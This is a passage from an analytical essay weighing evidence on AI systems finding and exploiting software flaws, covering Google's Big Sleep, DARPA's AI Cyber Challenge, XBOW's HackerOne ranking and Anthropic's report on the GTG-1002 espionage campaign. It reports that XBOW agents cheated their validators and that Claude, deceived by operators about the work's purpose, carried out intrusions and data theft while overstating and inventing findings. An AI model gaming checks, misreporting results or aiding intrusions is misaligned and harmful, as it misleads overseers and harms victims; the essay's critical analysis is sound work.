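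This led to 26 new flaws, which had survived hundreds of thousands of hours of earlier fuzzing, though OSS-Fuzz had helped fix 11,000 or more in eight years. One was in the cJSON project, in a function for which a person had already written a target. Google explains that running every line of a function does not guarantee finding its bugs, because a line may fail only under particular settings. The trade publication SC Media reports that an older Google model, code-bison, wrote the targets behind all 26, and that most of the flaws were out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory outside the area it should. A modest model was enough because the fuzzer, not the model, found the inputs that caused the crashes.

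Google highlighted CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library on which much of the internet depends. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google believed that none of the existing human-written targets could have found it. OpenSSL (2024) rated its severity low. The flaw concerns elliptic curves, which some encryption methods use, and it exposes an application only if outsiders can describe a curve to it in what OpenSSL's developers call an "exotic" format. No protocol that they knew of allows this. They couldn't easily rule out an attacker using the flaw to run code, but they thought a vulnerable application was unlikely to exist and saw no need for a special release. One of them, Viktor Dukhovni, wrote the fix, which came out a month after Google's report.

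The age of a flaw, the fame of the software and the raw number of flaws found are therefore poor guides to what an attacker could do with them.

In 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model by giving it source code and reading its answers, with no crashes to guide him. The code was ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. While checking this code by hand, he had already found a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes how he turned this known flaw into a test.

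He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, enough to find the flaw, and explained what ksmbd does. He told it to look for use-after-frees, urged it not to report doubtful ones, and ran the same query 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. He also counts 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, so either one is slightly off or a run or two produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.5, never found it.

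Even with a success rate of eight in a hundred, anyone can make finding the flaw likely by repeating the query. If runs are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.08, 28 runs give a 90 per cent chance of finding the flaw. They also produce about eight false alarms, and a person who doesn't know the answer in advance has to check every report.

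Heelan next gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines, to see whether a tool could hand it whole files. With more code, o3 found the known flaw less often, in one of 100 runs. By the same formula, a 90 per cent chance of finding it would require about 230 runs. Among the other reports, Heelan noticed a flaw that he had not known about. Two connections can share one login session, and if one logs off, ksmbd discards the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. From this report, Heelan also realised that his proposed repair for the first flaw was inadequate.

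The new flaw, CVE-2025-37899, was a zero-day in the kernel of a major operating system, and o3 found it without any tools. Heelan still did much of the work. He chose the code and the type of flaw, then picked the good report out of the rest, with a signal-to-noise ratio he estimates at about 1 to 50. A reader commented under his post that the new flaw closely resembled the one he was testing for, and that Heelan was the real discoverer because he had spotted it in the output. The objection has some merit, because o3 was looking for a type of mistake in a place where Heelan knew such mistakes occurred. Heelan replied that if you have a way to verify the results, it doesn't matter if 99 per cent are nonsense. That seems right, but it is hard to verify a flaw that depends on the exact timing of two connections. According to o3's report, an attacker could also use the flaw to run code inside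 the kernel, but Heelan's post contains no exploit that would prove it.

### Six days without human help

The strictest test of AI systems working "without human intervention" was the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The contest's semifinal had earlier turned Google's attention to SQLite. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, each with a system that combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. The teams could not touch their systems for about 143 hours. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the teams' code and the organisers' records. Each system had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. The 53 tasks came from real open-source projects, and each gave the system either a whole program or only a recent change.

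The organisers planted 63 flaws so that they could score the systems. Most were handmade imitations of past flaws, so the models could not simply remember the answers. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63, or 86 per cent, and repaired 43. DARPA describes the repairs as 68 per cent of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68 per cent of all the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those found. The systems also found 18 real flaws, one of which the software's maintainers had found at about the same time, and produced 11 repairs for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues give a later count of 25 real flaws in ten projects, with 12 repaired.

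Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer for up to six hours at a time, only on fuzz targets that led to a flaw, and it found 34 of the 63. It caught 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to language models. A model can learn a file format from the code that reads it and build a valid file, whereas a fuzzer's random changes mostly produce files that the program rejects. In 15 of those 22 cases, though, the system had a recent code change to work from, much as Big Sleep did.

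Because nobody was allowed to intervene, reliability mattered as much as skill. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and another scored badly on repairs because of a bug in how it submitted them. Team Atlanta's winning system gained most of its lead by continuing to run. Zhang and colleagues judge that a system that applied only basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

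Before the contest began, the organisers had also chosen the projects, made sure that the software would build, and supplied the fuzz targets through which the systems reached the code. Zhang and colleagues leave writing those targets and handling arbitrary software to a future contest in "full autonomy". An attacker's agent would have to do both, or have somebody do them for it.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is misleading because the $152 covers any successful task, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A task could be proof of a flaw, a repair, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle that links these together. The teams spent $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count. That total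 includes duplicate spending by teams that found the same flaws, so a single efficient system might find them for less. In a follow-up with bonus prizes, which ended in March 2026, the teams found 83 more flaws in over 30 pieces of software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

| Discovery | Who chose the target | Who or what checked the result | Working exploit from the AI system |
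|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, October 2024 | Google's researchers | A crash, then the researchers and SQLite's developers | None; "likely" exploitable |
| AI-assisted fuzzing, November 2024 | Google, from projects in its fuzzing service | Crashes, then each project's maintainers | None reported |
| o3, May 2025 | Heelan | Heelan, by reading the reports | None reported |
| Big Sleep, July 2025 | Google's staff, following threat intelligence | A Google analyst, credited as the finder | None reported; attackers were preparing to use the flaw |
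| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | The organisers | The organisers, by running the submitted inputs | None required |

Any claim that these discoveries met a condition is weakest in the last column. In the AI Cyber Challenge, an input that crashed the program was enough to prove a flaw. In an earlier DARPA contest, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems did attack one another with exploits, but the programs they attacked were written for the contest.

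However, nearly everyone involved was a defender. Defenders need only enough evidence to get a flaw repaired, and they have little reason to write an exploit for the Linux kernel, let alone publish one. The conditions concern what models can do, so the absence of exploits from these projects proves little. Test results are better evidence. The security company Forescout reported in 2026 that 55 per cent of the models it tried in 2025 had failed at basic vulnerability research, and 93 per cent had failed to develop an exploit. So in 2025, a model that could find a flaw usually could not exploit it.

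The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" adds a further requirement. An exploit for a component such as SQLite has to work on whole systems, each with its own settings and protections. For CVE-2025-6965, the attacker would have to find a way to inject database commands in each target. Flaws in common software are valuable to attackers because one good exploit may open many systems if they all use the component in the same way. But although OpenSSL runs on an enormous number of machines, its developers doubted that the 20-year-old flaw would work against any application.

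If AI had made usable zero-days abundant, as Karnofsky feared it might, more of them would probably have turned up in attacks. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, more than the 78 in 2024 but fewer than the record 100 in 2023. The count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and any effect of models released in 2026.

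### Exploits in 2026

In January 2026 Heelan tested exploit writing, the step that the earlier work had left out. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes how he built agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and had them write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. He switched on various modern protections against exploits and added handicaps, such as not letting the agents assume how the program's memory was arranged at the start. Depending on the scenario, an exploit had to open a command shell, write a file or connect back to an attacker's server. The agents built more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

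Heelan supplied the flaw and used only one target, so this test too fell far short of involving many critical systems. Still, it weakens the case for treating discovery as harmless until an exploit appears, because someone with a flaw-finding system like those of 2025 could now pass its results to an agent like Heelan's.

Forescout's results changed in the same direction. Every model in its 2026 tests could do vulnerability research, and half could produce working exploits on their own. The company also used AI to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, software that runs login pages for wi-fi networks, including one that its analysts had missed in an earlier manual review. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of early tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 quickly found serious flaws without special tools or prompts. One method it used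 unprompted was to look at past fixes, which is roughly what Google's researchers had set up Big Sleep to do in 2024.

Attackers had begun to benefit as well. In July 2025 Joyce wrote that her analysts had seen criminals use AI to flesh out code and improve phishing messages, but nothing game-changing. Ten months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals were planning together to use it against many victims at once. The exploit is a Python script that bypasses two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity at login, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The tool's developer had wrongly assumed in the code that something could be trusted. Exploiting such a mistake doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would not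 detect it, but a language model can identify what the code is meant to do and detect an exception that contradicts it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. Its evidence is mostly the script's style: a textbook layout, many tutorial-like explanations, and a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Models are good at spotting this type of flaw, however. It is also unclear from the script how much a person directed the work. Google doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

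It isn't clear whether anyone was ever attacked with the exploit. The group refers to an attacker "using" it, but also writes that Google's discovery may have prevented the planned campaign. Google worked with the tool's makers to disclose the flaw. The exploit works only for someone who already has a valid username and password. Even so, two-factor authentication is one of the protections in Meta's example of a hardened network, and the exploit bypasses it in one product.

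By the end of 2025, AI systems had clearly met the novelty requirement. They had found flaws that the makers of heavily tested software had missed, and in DARPA's contest they kept finding flaws for days without human help. But no one had shown that they could turn such flaws into working exploits, let alone for many hardened critical systems. By May 2026 there were working exploits too, but each was for a single program, and the one held by criminals required a stolen password.

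## What first place in a bug-bounty ranking shows

XBOW's AI penetration tester also searched for unknown flaws in 2025, but in live websites, and it had to prove that each flaw could be exploited. It topped HackerOne's US ranking that June. In *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*, Abdullahi (2025) called this the first documented case of an autonomous system "outperforming human experts on a large scale". The ranking supports a weaker claim, because HackerOne awards points for the number of accepted reports as well as their quality, and few of the best experts seem to compete for them.

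### From a list of websites to a confirmed flaw

HackerOne's customers offer hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than XBOW could afford to test, so it prioritised them to "maximize our return on investment". XBOW used language models, with some manual work, to extract the permitted websites from each customer's rules. (One customer removed XBOW from a programme that banned automatic scanners.) Its software then scored the sites on signals such as login forms, the technology in use and the presence of a firewall. It also compared text and screenshots to group near-identical copies of a site, since a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others.

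XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that a person then gives the agent a web address and perhaps some login details, and the agent works alone from there. On HackerOne, the agent had no access to the websites' source code. Each task had a time budget, and de Moor took more than 100 attempts at one task as a sign that engineers should adjust the model.

XBOW does not rely on the agent's own judgement that it has found a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explained why with the example of a medical test for a rare disease. The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a model is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not a flaw is present, and checks a million places, 100 of which have a flaw. It reports 99 of the flaws, but it also reports 1 per cent of the 999,900 sound places. That makes 9,999 false alarms, so only about one report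 in a hundred is real.

XBOW responded by requiring evidence that ordinary, non-AI code can check. An agent that reports a way to inject commands into a website's database must supply two web requests, one that makes the database wait one second and one that makes it wait five. A program called a validator sends both and times the replies. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opens the agent's link in a browser and checks whether the code runs.

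When XBOW tests its own copy of a program, it can hide a random string where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string has proved a flaw. XBOW couldn't plant strings on other companies' servers, so on HackerOne it relied on less strict checks like the timing test, some of which let through more false alarms. Agents also found ways to cheat. One passed the cross-site scripting check by submitting code in place of a web address, because the validator's author had forgotten to check the type of address. De Moor put the rate of false positives at between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on the type of flaw. Some of XBOW's validators also used a language model.

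XBOW describes the system as requiring "no human input", yet its security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne required. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, the platform's rules for AI systems, Prins wrote that these systems must not be fully autonomous "yet" and that human experts must investigate and confirm each potential flaw. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out that XBOW did not say how many findings its reviewers examined to arrive at the thousand or so that it submitted. Rejecting one in fifty would make the review close to a formality, whereas rejecting half would mean that people did a good part of the work that the ranking credited to the machine.

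### How HackerOne awards points

HackerOne ranks researchers by "reputation", a running total of points. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a researcher starts with 100 points and gains 7 when a customer accepts a report. A report that the customer finds true but not worth acting on ("informative") earns nothing. The researcher loses 5 points for a report that doesn't apply and 10 for spam. If the customer pays a bounty, the researcher gains another 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with that customer's average. A bounty that is large for a low-paying customer can therefore earn as many points as a much larger one from another customer.

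Reputation is a total, so it rises with the number of accepted reports. A hundred accepted reports without a bounty earn 700 points, while ten that each win a bounty in the top band earn 570. The total can rise even when most reports fail. If a share *p* of reports succeeds and each of the rest loses 5 points, the average gain per report is 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If the rest are merely informative, any success rate above zero raises the total.

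The US ranking compares the reputation researchers gained over a chosen period and includes only those who have listed the US in their profile, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*. TechSpot reported that XBOW scored nearly 25 per cent higher than its closest human rival.

HackerOne has long known about the effect of volume. Its announcement *Expanding Reputation* said that the total "occasionally obscured quality over quantity" and introduced two averages to correct for this. Signal is the average number of points per report, and Impact, on a scale from 0 to 50, is the average per bounty. Michiel Prins, the HackerOne co-founder who wrote the rules for AI systems, told CyberScoop that XBOW had a score of around 17. CyberScoop calls this a reputation score, but the number makes sense only as Impact. A bounty somewhat below a customer's average earns 15 points and one above it earns 25,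 so a score of 17 suggests that most of XBOW's finds were ordinary. XBOW could have placed differently with the same record on HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard*, which multiplies reputation by a researcher's standing on both averages.

### What happened to XBOW's reports

XBOW reported nearly 1,060 submissions, but the outcomes it listed add up to 1,044. The table uses the points from HackerOne's current rules, not counting any bounty.

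| Outcome | Reports | Share | Points per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved (accepted and fixed) | 130 | 12% | +7 |
| Triaged (accepted, not fixed) | 303 | 29% | +7, lost if the customer closes the report without resolving it |
| New | 33 | 3% | None yet |
| Pending review | 125 | 12% | None yet |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% | −5 to +2 |
| Informative | 209 | 20% | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% | −5, or 0 if the researcher withdraws it |

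Customers had accepted 433 reports, or 41 per cent. They had accepted 49 per cent of the reports they had decided on, which excludes the 158 that were new or pending. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) gives the same validity rate, 49 per cent, for all the AI systems on the platform. XBOW was presumably a large part of that group.

The 49 per cent figure understates how often XBOW was right. Most duplicates are probably real flaws that somebody else reported first, and counting them as correct raises the rate to 72 per cent. XBOW explained that many of the informative reports concerned flaws that a customer's rules excluded, such as those in another company's software. But owners learn nothing new from a duplicate, so 49 per cent is a fair estimate of how often XBOW gave customers new information they wanted. The company's figures contradict its statement that owners confirmed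 "every submission" as a real, actionable problem.

The 433 accepted reports would have earned at most 3,031 points before bounties, and 70 per cent of those points came from reports nobody had yet resolved. XBOW wrote that most of these went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which invite reports but pay no bounty.

XBOW also reported how customers had rated the severity of its submissions from the last 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were therefore high or critical, compared with about 28 per cent of valid reports across HackerOne in the year to June 2025, which suggests that XBOW's finds were not unusually trivial. The comparison somewhat favours XBOW, though, because its figures include reports that customers had not accepted. Customers had rated 885 reports but accepted only 433 in all, so more than half of the rated reports were duplicates, rejected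 or still waiting.

### Which experts the system outranked

The strongest reason to take XBOW's result seriously is that outside companies, such as Toyota, IBM, PayPal and Sony, owned the targets and decided which reports to accept. XBOW also found a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, software that many companies use for remote access. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines, but it was a cross-site scripting flaw, so an attacker would probably still have had to lure a user into opening a link. XBOW had grown very quickly by June. In early 2025 it ranked 11th in the US, with 65 reports since the previous September.

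The system's speed may matter more than its rank. According to Futurism, De Moor told Bloomberg that a manual penetration test costs about $18,000 and can take weeks. XBOW says its system needs a few hours. In the top Hacker News comment, a user argued that the web is full of easy flaws that skilled people don't want to spend time on, so a machine that finds them cheaply is valuable even if experts could do better. Criminals could benefit for the same reason. In June 2025, however, the system cost more to run than it earned in bounties.

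The same commenter doubted that XBOW had beaten the best researchers, because most programmes pay little and top researchers work elsewhere, often in salaried jobs. Another participant counted 22 of 24 closed XBOW reports accepted by Disney, and 3 of 43 by AT&T. According to a reply, Disney pays nothing and AT&T pays up to $5,000. The difference fits the idea that easy flaws survive where no bounty attracts competitors, but AT&T's rules also exclude more kinds of flaw, and two customers are too few to settle the question.

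The competitors also had unequal time and resources. Only 29 per cent of the researchers in HackerOne's survey hack for at least 30 hours a week, while XBOW had a staff, more than $117 million in funding and software that could run day and night. After complaints, HackerOne listed individuals separately from companies and other groups. A ranking by income would look different, since HackerOne's best-paid researcher earned $1,079,738 in a year.

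XBOW also mostly found flaws that are easy to check automatically. Casey Ellis, the founder of a rival platform, told CyberScoop that systems like it find flaws that are easy to test for and "easy to programmatically confirm". Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged in a Hacker News reply, preserved on the mirror site frontpage, that there was a lot of cross-site scripting, which he attributed to how common it is. The validators also skew the finds toward such flaws, because XBOW can only submit in bulk what a program can check.

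Validators work poorly for flaws in business logic, where every part of a website does what its programmer intended but the whole can be abused, as when a shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice. No crash or delay reveals the mistake, so a validator would have to know how refunds are supposed to work. The limit seems to lie partly in the checking, because an agent did find a way around the access rules in Redmine, a project-management program, when XBOW's staff planted secret strings there by hand.

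HackerOne wrote in *Hacking in the Age of AI* that individual researchers still found most of the flaws with serious consequences for a business. HackerOne sells access to those researchers, so it has an interest in saying so. More than a year later, its chief executive, Kara Sprague, made a similar point in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, telling Zorz (2026) that AI is good at familiar flaws but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business operates. She added that payments to researchers, many of whom use AI, had risen 26 per cent in the first half of 2026.

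The comparison has moved further in AI's favour for flaws in source code. Michigan Public (2026) quoted Alex Stamos, the security chief of an AI software-security company, as saying in April that language models had passed "human capability for bug finding". The article's examples include the Linux kernel and a project whose maintainer used AI to flag more than 100 bugs in code that people had already reviewed repeatedly. Stamos and Sprague can both be right, because spotting a coding mistake and understanding a company's refund policy are different skills.

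A direct trial would test "better than human experts" more cleanly than a ranking does, and XBOW had run one the year before. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) describes how the company compared its system with professional testers on 104 exercises that security firms wrote for the purpose. The exercises were artificial, but everyone faced the same ones, and nobody could gain by submitting more reports or choosing easier customers. The title claims only that the system matches a top professional.

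### What a rank could contribute to a trigger

XBOW stopped competing for rank soon after its system came first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. Waisman wrote that the company had answered its question about whether AI could match human hackers. It would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release and use HackerOne mainly to try out experimental abilities. When XBOW (2026) announced a further $120 million from investors in March 2026, at a valuation of more than $1 billion, de Moor still cited the leaderboard as proof that the technology worked.

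None of the published halt conditions or red lines mentions a rank, with good reason, because a rank can change while a system's abilities stay the same. A system can rise when its rivals are less active, and XBOW lost its place among individuals when HackerOne divided the list. Meta does treat professional-level performance on difficult hacking exercises as a warning sign, but de Moor's trial is closer to that test than a leaderboard is.

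The reports behind the rank are better evidence than the rank itself. They are most relevant to the part of OpenAI's High threshold about automating "discovery and exploitation", since the agents both found flaws and proved that the flaws could be exploited. People chose the targets beforehand and reviewed the results afterwards. The reports are also evidence of novelty, although a flaw in one company's website is worth much less to an attacker than one in software that thousands of companies run.

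The evidence on hardened targets is thin. XBOW selected its HackerOne targets for their likely return, and by its own description they ranged from the latest technology to 30-year-old systems, although Waisman called them "hardened". The reports also don't show what harm the system could do, because an agent's task ended once it had proved a flaw. It never had to move through a company's network, avoid its defenders or take anything of value.

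## How autonomous the 2025 espionage campaign was

Unlike XBOW's agent, Claude Code moved through victims' networks and copied their data in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyber attack to proceed "without substantial human intervention". Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the attackers still needed a human operator. Both statements can be true because Claude did most of the work and people approved its most important steps. The Beijing red line uses the word "autonomously", and whether this campaign meets that description depends on how one measures autonomy.

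### What Claude did and what people did

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said a "handful" of the intrusions succeeded but gave no exact number. CyberScoop overstated the breaches, writing that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, while heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* understated them by crediting Anthropic with preventing the attack.

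The attackers first wrote a framework, software that gave Claude its tasks, tracked each attack and carried results between sessions. According to Klein, an operator then entered a target and clicked a button. The framework connected Claude to network scanners, password crackers and similar programs through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. Nearly all of these programs were ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools. The operators also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

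Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several organisations at once and looked for weak points | Reviewed the findings before testing began |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Found flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and, after approval, used them | Approved exploitation |
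| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials, worked out which systems each one opened, and moved between systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the systems, credentials and data it had found | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

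Claude had considerable autonomy within each phase. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the victim's whole network and identified the databases and other high-value systems. At a technology company, it searched the stolen material for proprietary information. It could also resume a campaign after several days without an operator reconstructing what had happened.

Two of the approvals were looser than the table suggests. Anthropic wrote in its overview that people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, but its description of the fourth phase limits their role to reviewing the credentials and authorising access to "particularly sensitive systems", which implies that Claude could enter less sensitive ones without approval. The approval for taking data came late. In Anthropic's database example, Claude had already downloaded the results to a "local system" when the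 operator approved the "final exfiltration targets". Anthropic doesn't explain whose system this was. If it belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's systems, and the operator was only deciding what to keep.

### Autonomy by effort

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical work", and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the "total effort". The two figures add up to 100 per cent but describe slightly different things, since total effort could include choosing targets and building the framework, while tactical work presumably does not. In its shorter public summary, the company credits AI with 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". It based the estimate on the operation's pace, request volume and patterns of activity, but published no calculation.

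Anthropic's two worked examples allow a rough check because they give times for both Claude and the human operator. If Claude works for *a* minutes and the operator for *h* minutes, the human share of the time is *h* / (*h* + *a*). For example, if the operator spends two minutes reviewing an hour of Claude's work, the human share is 2/62, or 3.2 per cent.

| Example | Claude | Operator | Human share, shortest times | Human share, longest times | Widest possible range |
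|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3.2% | 4.0% | 0.8–14.3% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4.0% | 5.3% | 1.4–14.3% |

The widest range comes from pairing the shortest review with the longest run, and the longest review with the shortest run. Longer runs probably needed longer reviews, so a human share of 3 to 5 per cent is more plausible. That is well below Anthropic's 10 to 20 per cent, most likely because the examples leave out tasks such as choosing the target.

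But clock time is a crude measure of work. Claude may have spent some of its hours waiting for slow scans, and several copies of it worked at once, so an hour on the clock could contain many hours of machine work. Klein told CyberScoop that the job would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. By that measure, the human share of the labour was a tenth if there was one operator and a fifth if there were two. These figures happen to match Anthropic's range, but the company hasn't disclosed how many operators there were.

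These figures all leave out the time spent building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Suppose, for illustration, that it took 400 hours. With 30 targets, that is about 13 hours per target, more than Claude's 3 to 10 hours in the two examples combined, so people would have done most of the work. It would be only eight minutes per target if there were 3,000. The human share of effort can therefore fall a lot just because a campaign gets bigger, even if the AI becomes no more capable.

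Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude. If the attackers planned the operation in meetings, tried things by hand or repaired the framework on their own machines, its records would not show it, so the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent may be too low.

The company's other argument for autonomy is speed. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) That pace rules out an operator approving each command. It is much weaker evidence about who was making the decisions, because an ordinary network scanner also sends many requests per second while following a fixed list. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, complained that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. If Anthropic counted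 the scanners' requests as Claude's work, its estimate overstates how much the model did.

### Autonomy by decision

The campaign looks much less autonomous when measured by decisions rather than time. A person made the decision at all three authorisation gates that Anthropic names, which came before exploitation, before the use of stolen credentials, and before the final choice of data to take. In its summary, the company counts "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign, and CyberScoop found at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram at which a person checks Claude's output or sends it back for more work. An operation can therefore be about 95 per cent automated by time even if a person makes every decision to escalate.

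Anthropic sometimes blurs this difference. It says the framework "autonomously progressed" from reconnaissance to data theft, but it also says people approved the progression. The phrase makes sense only if it refers to what happened between those approvals.

A gate matters more if the operator catches mistakes there, because an attack without it would then fail more often. The most useful number would be how often the operators rejected or corrected Claude's proposals, but Anthropic hasn't published it. Easterly asked for similar information, including how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was.

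The mistakes Anthropic reported suggest that the campaign needed some human review. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic says the attackers therefore had to validate all of Claude's results carefully, and calls this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

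That is hard to reconcile with an operator who spends two to ten minutes reviewing up to four hours of work. Perhaps software did most of the checking. It can confirm that an exploit worked when the target sends back a signal, and it can test a password by trying to log in. Deciding whether a document is secret or already public takes more judgement, but a less careful attacker could skip that review, take everything and sort it later.

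The group's working hours also suggest that the campaign depended on human operators. Klein said that the group mostly operated from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. He offered this as evidence of where the attackers were. A fully autonomous agent could have worked through the night, but the campaign apparently stopped when its operators went home. The runs in Anthropic's examples lasted between one and six hours, short enough to fit inside an office day.

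### The case against Anthropic's account

Many security experts doubted Anthropic's account, and their most common complaint was that it left out indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations recognise the same attack on their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that without them the report gave defenders nothing they could act on. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasted the report with a recent publication on Chinese espionage by CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. The Stack pointed out that Anthropic had not named any of the open-source tools. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators for a suspected China-linked group that it believed was using language models.

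Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. This helps those organisations, but the public still can't check the account. Publishing the indicators would not have settled how autonomous the campaign was, because an attacker's internet address can show that an attack took place but not whether a person or a model chose the next command. The evidence for that is in Anthropic's logs of what the operators asked and what Claude did.

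Outsiders therefore have to take the 80 to 90 per cent figure largely on trust from Anthropic, which sells the model. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online. Anthropic benefits when its models look powerful, but it also disclosed in the report that spies had used its product against companies and governments, and that the product had invented some of its results. Both disclosures would be unusual in an advertisement.

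Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 per cent figure and thought that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, agreed that the attacks were "trivial" but found it new and frightening that an AI had largely coordinated them.

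Wilkes has the stronger argument about autonomy. Using known tools makes the campaign less novel, but an agent that runs them without help is still acting on its own. Mitrokotsa's point about scripts is more serious, because a script can try every stolen password on every machine. But a script can't easily read an unfamiliar company's databases and judge which contents are proprietary, as Anthropic reports Claude did. If that part of the account is accurate, Claude did more than ordinary automation.

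Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, is quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* as refusing to believe that attackers can get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time when other users run into refusals and invented answers. Murray also doubted the models' reliability, and suggested that unreliability might explain why the attackers got into so few of their targets.

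The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Claude's share of the work, though Tentler seems to treat it as a success rate. An agent can do nine-tenths of the work and still fail against most of its targets, as Claude apparently did. The attackers also had advantages over an ordinary user, including a purpose-built framework and people to check the results. Murray's explanation for the low success rate is plausible, but Anthropic was also banning accounts during the campaign, which may have cut some attacks short. It is also unknown how many of the same 30 organisations a skilled human team would have broken into.

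The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 November that he was not familiar with the report. He objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. Besides the working hours, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. He said he couldn't disclose all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it strange that such a group would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and wondered whether the group had wanted to be seen. The operators' identity makes little difference to the estimate of autonomy, since Claude's share of the work was the same whoever they were.

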